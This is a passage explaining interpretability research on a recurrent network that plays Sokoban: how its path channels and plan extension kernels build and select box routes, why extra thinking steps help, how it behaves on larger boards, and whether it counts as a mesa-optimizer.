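Some cycles probably have nothing to do with thinking. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the figure for DRC(1,1) is lower because more of its cycles are accidental. By the same reasoning, up to a quarter of DRC(3,3)'s early cycles are accidental, or about 18% going by the exchange of *N* steps for *N* steps.

A level built for the study shows how the agent can walk in a circle by accident. A single box sits next to its target, and two equally long paths lead to the far side of the box. The agent takes three steps along the path on the right, then turns back and goes left, completing a six-step cycle that loses it 0.6 points. The level is so easy that the agent had hardly anything to work out, and it seems to have switched between two plans of equal value. In a more extreme case, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. It pushes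 one on, pushes it off again to make room for the other, and never finishes. Such loops are rare, and they are not pacing in the usual sense because they involve pushing boxes, but they do repeat positions.

Indecision could also explain some of the cycles that thinking steps remove. If the network's preferences keep changing while its stored state fills, the agent may wander and end up where it started. Free thinking steps would let the preferences settle first, so the wandering would disappear even though it had never helped the agent. Most cycles would also begin early under this explanation. The retraining with a lightly penalized idle action is harder to explain this way, because an agent whose preferences merely keep changing would have no particular reason to stand still. Later probes of the network also gave some evidence against indecision, since the plan they read improved faster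 per step during cycles than during other moves at the same stage of a level.

Even when a cycle gains time, the network need not represent that it needs more time. Its preference for a particular push could simply grow stronger as it works out where the boxes should go. Until that preference is strong, the agent would mostly walk, and walking without pushing anything in a small room often leads back to the same square. Training would then only have to preserve this hesitation on levels where rushing loses more reward than the extra steps do.

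## 2025 to 2026: how the Sokoban agent's weights build a plan

By 2025, researchers had used probes to show that the Sokoban agent's activations encode a direction of travel for the boxes, square by square, and that editing those activations can redirect a box. The probes couldn't show how the network works out the directions. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues looked for the answer in the weights of DRC(3,3), the network whose pacing the FAR.AI team had described a year earlier. Their 2025 study, *Interpreting learned search*, was published at ICLR in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. It explains fairly well how the network finds a route for one box, but much less well how it chooses the order in which to move the boxes.

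### Reading the plan without a probe

The hidden states of the network's three layers contain 96 *channels*, each a map of the board with one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 by hand. In the ones they call *path channels*, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will later move from there in that channel's direction. For the five-move solution in the small room from the first section, a box-right channel would be high on the box's starting square and on the next square to the right, and a box-down channel would be high on the square above the target.

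Reading such a map doesn't require training a probe. The box-direction probe that the team trained in 2024 took a weighted sum of 192 numbers for each square, and a path channel is just one of those numbers. Reading the channel directly removes the risk that a trained probe has worked out the answer itself. It is also much easier to trace which of the network's weights write to a single channel than to a mixture of 192.

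Channels still need some preparation before they can be read, because many of their maps are offset from the board by a square or two and some have the opposite sign. One box-down channel, for example, becomes strongly negative where a box will move down. The researchers found each offset by trying every shift of up to two squares in each direction and keeping the one that fit best.

They sorted the channels into these groups:

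| Group | Channels | What a high value marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will move from this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will move from this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Movement in two or more directions |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | The agent's next move |
| Next action, over the whole board | 4 | The same move, copied to every square |
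| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel from simple facts about the game. Predictions based only on the current board, such as the positions of the boxes and targets, had a correlation of just 0.21 with the box-movement channels. Adding the agent's and boxes' future moves raised the correlation to 0.66. For the channels that mark objects, it rose only from 0.71 to 0.77, as expected if they describe the present. For the unlabeled channels, it rose from 0.16 to 0.40, so they probably hold some information about future moves too.

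The researchers then tested which channels store the results that the network carries over from earlier game steps. They replaced the stored values of a group of channels with those the network would produce from a blank state after seeing only the previous board. This keeps what the network can compute in one step and removes anything it built up over several. Doing this to the 59 path channels (box, agent and combined) cut the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also replaced the values of 37 randomly chosen path channels, and this cut the share by 41.3%. The path channels therefore store most of the carried-over results, though the 10.5% drop from the other channels is not negligible.

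They also edited the channels in 10,000 positions to make the agent do something else. Edits to the box-movement channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the 2024 probe. The margins of error overlap, so the channels do at least about as well as the probe but not clearly better. For the agent's own movements, the channels succeeded in 53.2% of cases and the probe in 20.7%. The researchers attribute the modest 53.2% to positions in which the agent was pushing a box, where these channels don't control the move. All four figures count an edit as successful if any of the alternative directions worked, so the success rate for a particular direction can be lower. When Taufeeque and colleagues averaged over all directions in 2024, the box probe succeeded in 49.3% of cases.

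### Two boxes on the same square

To represent a whole solution, the network may have to record several arrows for one square, and their order. For example, one box may pass through a square going right, and another may later pass through it going down.

The Sokoban agent represents its plan in separate short-term and long-term channels. Short-term channels predict moves in the next ten steps or so, and long-term channels predict moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. The researchers measured both with AUC, the probability that a channel's activation is higher on a random square where the move happens than on one where it doesn't. Together, the channels scored above 95% up to 50 steps ahead. When two boxes cross the same square, the second box's direction appears in a long-term channel well in advance. It enters the short-term channel, mainly through the input gate, only after the first box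 has moved on.

The plan persists mostly because the network reads its hidden state on each pass and writes the paths out again. This is slightly surprising, since the cell state is the longer-term store. But when the researchers replaced the cell state with its average value at the start of every game step, the network's performance fell by only 21%, and replacing the forget gate's values reduced it by less than 3%. Because the filters that write out the paths do so on each pass, they can also change the plan.

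### Growing a route from both ends

The process starts in the encoder. Its two layers apply filters to the picture of the room with no nonlinear step between them, so the researchers could multiply those filters with the next one to get a single nine-by-nine filter from the picture to a path channel's gate. Such a filter can detect a box or a target up to four squares away. For a rightward channel, it typically switches on the squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target. The network therefore begins with fragments of path at both the box and the target.

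Other filters, which the researchers call *plan extension kernels*, lengthen these fragments. A kernel is a three-by-three block of weights that connects one channel to another, or to itself. The following lines idealize what they do, leaving out the gates and the shifted maps. Here *x* counts columns from the left, *y* is the row, and *w* and *u* are positive weights:

```
right(x, y)  gains  w · right(x−1, y)     forward, straight on
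right(x, y)  gains  w · right(x+1, y)     backward, straight on
down(x, y)   gains  u · right(x−1, y)     forward, with a turn
right(x, y)  gains  u · down(x+1, y)      backward, with a turn
```

Some weights extend a path forward. If a box will move right from one square, it will arrive on the next, and these weights add to the chance that it keeps going right from there. Other weights extend a path backward. If the plan has a box moving down from some square, the box must first get to that square, and it might do so from the left. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to continue straight until something stops it, and only then turns.

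The researchers show this clean pattern by averaging over many kernels, and they note that most individual box-down kernels don't have the ideal shape. The network may spread each rule over several irregular kernels that add up to it, or some of these kernels may also have other functions.

A rule that always adds the next square would send paths through walls and past targets. The encoder and the channels that mark objects prevent this by adding negative values at walls, at targets and next to boxes. In one example, the contributions of the rightward kernels spill onto the squares of the box and the target, and the negative values cancel them.

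The same negative values let the network abandon a path. An extension kernel multiplies the value on the neighboring square, so it passes on negative values as well as positive ones. When a path growing forward from a box hits a dead end, the backward kernel carries the negative value from the end of the path toward its start, weakening each square in turn. The conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, show a route that runs into a wall and fades in this way. When the researchers removed the negative values, the agent ignored the wall.

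They tested this more widely by changing the negative values on a path to positive and checking whether the neighboring square kept its activation. It did in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels also help the agent choose between directions and avoid pushes that lose the level. The researchers think this lowered the second figure, but they didn't filter out those cases to confirm it.

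The network also has to turn the box's route into moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it and move down, so one kernel copies a box-down channel into an agent-down channel, shifted up by one square. The agent's channels have their own extension kernels, which connect the agent to the square where it must start pushing. Four channels then pick out the next move at the agent's square, and four more spread it across the board, where the output layers read it. Editing these eight channels controls the agent's move almost every time.

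### Choosing between two equal routes

The researchers built a level in which a box has two equally good routes to its target, down and then right, or right and then down. By the second tick, the encoder's fragments show both routes in the path channels, and the box-down and box-right channels have similar values on the box's square. The extension kernels continue to lengthen the paths until the eighth tick. On the sixth tick, the box-down channel dominates on the box's square and the right-first route fades.

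A *winner-takes-all* mechanism makes this choice. The short-term channels for different directions have negative weights between them, so each lowers the others on the same square, while each has a positive weight to itself. A small lead therefore grows. In a toy version with invented numbers, each direction's next value is 1.5 times its own value minus half of its rival's:

```
              down    right
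start         0.52    0.48
1 pass        0.54    0.46
2 passes      0.58    0.42
3 passes      0.66    0.34
4 passes      0.82    0.18
5 passes      1.14   −0.14
```

The gap doubles on every pass. If the two started exactly equal in this toy, they would stay equal, but in the real network "down" strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does, which breaks the tie. The long-term channels aren't part of the competition, so a plan for later can remain on a square where another direction has won for now.

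When the researchers set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This is good evidence that the network uses those weights to choose between routes, at least in this level.

The network favors the route that connects first, and if two routes connect at the same time, the one with the stronger activation. In another level, one route to the target is 13 squares long and the other seven. The researchers wrote both routes into the network's starting state, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and kept the longer one, which reached the target with a higher activation. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network kept the short one. In ordinary play, the network usually chooses the shorter route because paths grow at similar speeds and a shorter one is complete sooner.

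The competition between directions also appears early in training. In saved copies of the network, the weights had the right signs, positive within a direction and negative between directions, after 19 million of the two billion training steps. Most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared by 70 million. One might expect this order if extra time helps only once the network can settle on a route. But the researchers' measure reaches its maximum as soon as the signs are right, however small the weights are, and the weights kept growing long afterward.

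### Why extra ticks help

The best behavioral clue that this agent plans was that it solved more levels when given extra thinking steps, and its kernels suggest a fairly simple reason. They reach only neighboring squares, so each end of a path can grow by at most one square per layer pass, or three squares per tick. In practice the paths grow more slowly. On a 20-by-20 level, the researchers found that they extended seven to ten squares from the box and from the target within four game steps.

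From this one can make an idealized count of how long a route takes to complete. It assumes that both ends grow at a constant two squares per game step and meet without hitting a dead end:

```
both ends together     2 + 2 = 4 squares per game step
12-square route        12 / 4 = 3 game steps =  9 ticks
24-square route        24 / 4 = 6 game steps = 18 ticks
```

A real route would often take longer, because paths may have to fade and start again, and the agent can't move the box until its own path has reached the box. The count also treats the squares that the encoder fills immediately as if the path had grown into them.

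The order of magnitude is about right, since the agent's success rate leveled off after about six thinking steps, by which time even long routes in an eight-by-eight room should have had time to connect. Routes for different boxes also grow at the same time, because the filters act on the whole board at once, so four boxes need not take four times as long as one. This may be why the time the agent needed was so weakly related to the number of positions A* search had to examine.

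Taufeeque and colleagues showed that these filters exist, that paths lengthen over successive ticks, and that blocking the competition between directions leaves two routes active. The claim that the extra levels solved after thinking steps are ones where some route was unfinished is an inference. For instance, they did not weaken the extension kernels on ordinary levels to see whether the agent needed more thinking steps to do equally well.

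This mechanism also fits some of the agent's other behavior. Without thinking steps, the agent tends to deliver its nearest boxes too early. Short routes connect before long ones, so a nearby box may be ready to move while the network is still completing the other routes. Walking in a circle gives those routes time to connect. The agent also handled seven boxes well after training on four, which makes sense if each box and target starts its own route fragments and the same filters extend all of them.

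The account is weakest on the order in which the agent moves the boxes. In the level where the agent failed without thinking steps, it had blocked one box's path by delivering another too soon. The kernels stop a path next to a box that is already there, but to avoid this mistake the network has to account for where a box will be after a later push. The researchers don't explain how it does so. They also report that the agent sometimes moves one box partway, switches to another and then returns to the first to save steps. They can't say how or when it decides to switch.

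### Boards larger than any in training

If the same filters build paths everywhere, they should also work on larger boards. This is hard to test because the network's final layers, which have about 800,000 weights, take in the whole ten-by-ten board as one long list and can't accept any other size.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced these layers with a much smaller set of probes with 135 parameters. The probes read the next move on each square of the last layer, and the network then combines their answers across the board. This version picked the same move as the original layers 77.9% of the time on medium levels. They ran it on a collection of levels made for human players, with a limit of 1,000 steps:

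| Size of level | Solved |
|---|---|
| No dimension above 10 | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| One dimension above 10 | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Both dimensions above 10 | 64 of 484 (13%) |

Impressively, the network solved 64 boards larger than any it had seen, including one that measured 13 by 17. Its success fell steeply with size, which shows that its method doesn't work equally well at every scale, though larger levels also tend to have more boxes and harder solutions.

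A zig-zag level is one long corridor that runs back and forth across the board, so there is only one way to go and the main difficulty is the distance. The network solved these levels up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 upward, however many thinking steps it had. More thinking steps should have fixed this if the only problem were that a long path needs more time.

The 2025 analysis of the activations shows why they didn't. A path gets weaker as it grows, and in the original network it fades out after about 10 to 15 squares. As a simplified illustration, suppose each square receives 0.82 times the activation of the one before:

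```
original          0.82            after 15 squares: 0.82^15 ≈ 0.05
scaled by 1.2     0.82 × 1.2 ≈ 0.98    after 15 squares: ≈ 0.79
scaled by 1.4     0.82 × 1.4 ≈ 1.15    after 15 squares: ≈ 7.9
```

In this toy model, the fifteenth square settles at about 5% of the starting value, no matter how many passes go by. The Sokoban network trained only on rooms of eight by eight squares inside the walls, so it had little reason to learn to carry a path any farther.

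Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying the weights that read the hidden states by 1.2. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of a level that requires backing out of a wrong path. The unchanged network had solved this level at 20 by 20 but failed at 30 by 30. The researchers had predicted the cause of the failure from the activations and fixed it without retraining, which strongly supports their account of how paths grow.

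Scaling the weights by 1.4 made things worse. On the 40-by-40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop it couldn't back out of, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. In the toy version, a factor above 1 has a similar effect because every path gets stronger as it grows and becomes hard to suppress. On much larger boards, paths faded even with the weights scaled by 1.2.

The scaling doesn't test the extension kernels alone, because it strengthens every filter that reads a hidden state, including those for the competition between directions and those that nobody has explained. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well, so the repair may depend partly on keeping the different mechanisms in balance.

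### Four more networks and 21 unexplained channels

Because a single trained network could have learned an unusual solution, Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more copies of DRC(3,3) from different random starting weights and looked for the same parts. To avoid labeling several hundred channels by hand, they wrote a program that labels any channel that predicts a particular kind of future move with an AUC above 0.95.

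The program found between 28 and 38 planning channels in each of the five networks, including the original. All five had short-term and long-term channels, though one of the new networks had only two long-term ones. The averaged extension kernels looked alike in every network, with strong weights in the direction of travel and near-zero weights elsewhere. Most of the networks had the clear winner-takes-all pattern.

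The program's labels aren't fully reliable. When the researchers checked them against their own, the program had found all the channels that spread the next move over the board and three of the four that hold the move at the agent's square, but its F1 score for box and agent channels was 73.7%. The replication also covers only one design trained on one game. The researchers note that a transformer, or a network with a different kind of memory, might learn something else.

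In the original network, 21 channels still have no label. In their list of channels, the researchers describe these as "not very useful", but elsewhere they write that some are occasionally important and seem to play a role on harder levels. They are confident that the unlabeled channels affect the agent's move only through the short-term path channels, because several of these path channels predict the next move with an AUC above 99%. This is suggestive, but a channel can predict a move almost perfectly without being the only thing that determines it.

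The unlabeled channels may be responsible for some of the network's odder choices. The researchers found that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes makes the network choose a different plan for reasons unrelated to which plan is better. The known mechanisms explain how the network builds and selects routes, but they aren't always enough to predict which one it will select.

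### Transition model, value function and mesa-optimizer

A classical planning program has a *transition model*, which gives the position that follows from each move, and a *value function*, which estimates how good a position is. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network has learned something similar to both.

The researchers propose the extension kernels as the transition model. The kernels encode that a box pushed right moves one square to the right, and their negative values at walls rule out impossible pushes. But they only predict where one box goes next, whereas a program such as A* computes the position of every box after each push. The researchers note that the network has no unified representation of the state and treats each box separately. "Partial transition model" is therefore a fair description, because the kernels lack the part needed to foresee that two boxes will get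 in each other's way.

The argument that the network has a value function is based on the strength of activations in the path channels. Activation that spreads along a path raises or lowers all of it, and the strongest direction wins on each square. In 2024 the team trained a probe to find an estimate of each plan's value, but it failed, which contributed to their low-confidence conclusion that the network doesn't search. The probe may have failed because a plan's value is the strength of its own activations, so there was no separate estimate to find.

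However, this "value" doesn't measure what the training rewarded. Because of the step penalty, a 13-square route should be worth less than a seven-square one, yet the network kept the longer route when both connected at the same time. Activation strength seems to measure how firmly a path connects a box to a target. The researchers acknowledge that it ignores length, and in their conference slides they more cautiously call it "sort of a value function". The network also produces an ordinary estimate of future reward. They think it does this by counting the active squares in the path channels, but they haven't established this.

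Whether this counts as search depends on how much evaluation the word requires. In the level with two equal routes, the network generated both and kept one. But it chose a direction at the box two ticks before the paths finished growing, so it probably did not compare the outcomes of two completed routes. The plan fragments competed on strength locally, square by square, and the rest of the plan followed from the winning fragment.

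Taufeeque and colleagues' strongest claim is that the network is a mesa-optimizer. When they first used the label, in *Pacing outside the box*, their main evidence was the network's gain from thinking steps. By 2025 they could also identify the goal and the process inside the network. The paths end at targets, the filters find ways to get boxes there, and failed paths lose strength. They write that their work settles the question of whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist, and that the answer is yes. They also say the network's goal differs from its training reward, though only in benign ways, such as ignoring the cost of each step.

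The slides define a mesa-optimizer as an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer. The Sokoban network meets this definition if favoring whichever route connects first counts as optimizing. A stricter reader could object that an optimizer should compare options by how well they serve the goal, whereas the network kept a route nearly twice as long as necessary. But the researchers had written that route into the network's starting state, and in normal play the network usually settles on the shorter route.

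Even if the label fits, it may not imply much. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about earlier work at FAR.AI that led to the Sokoban research, describes a much smaller network that solves mazes. It marks dead ends as negative and works backward, marking a junction negative if every branch leading to it is negative. The post calls this network "technically a learned optimizer", since it can connect any two points in a maze, but considers it of little use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers because it can pursue so few goals. The Sokoban agent solves much harder problems, in part by spreading negative values back from dead ends in a similar way, but it too has only one kind of goal.
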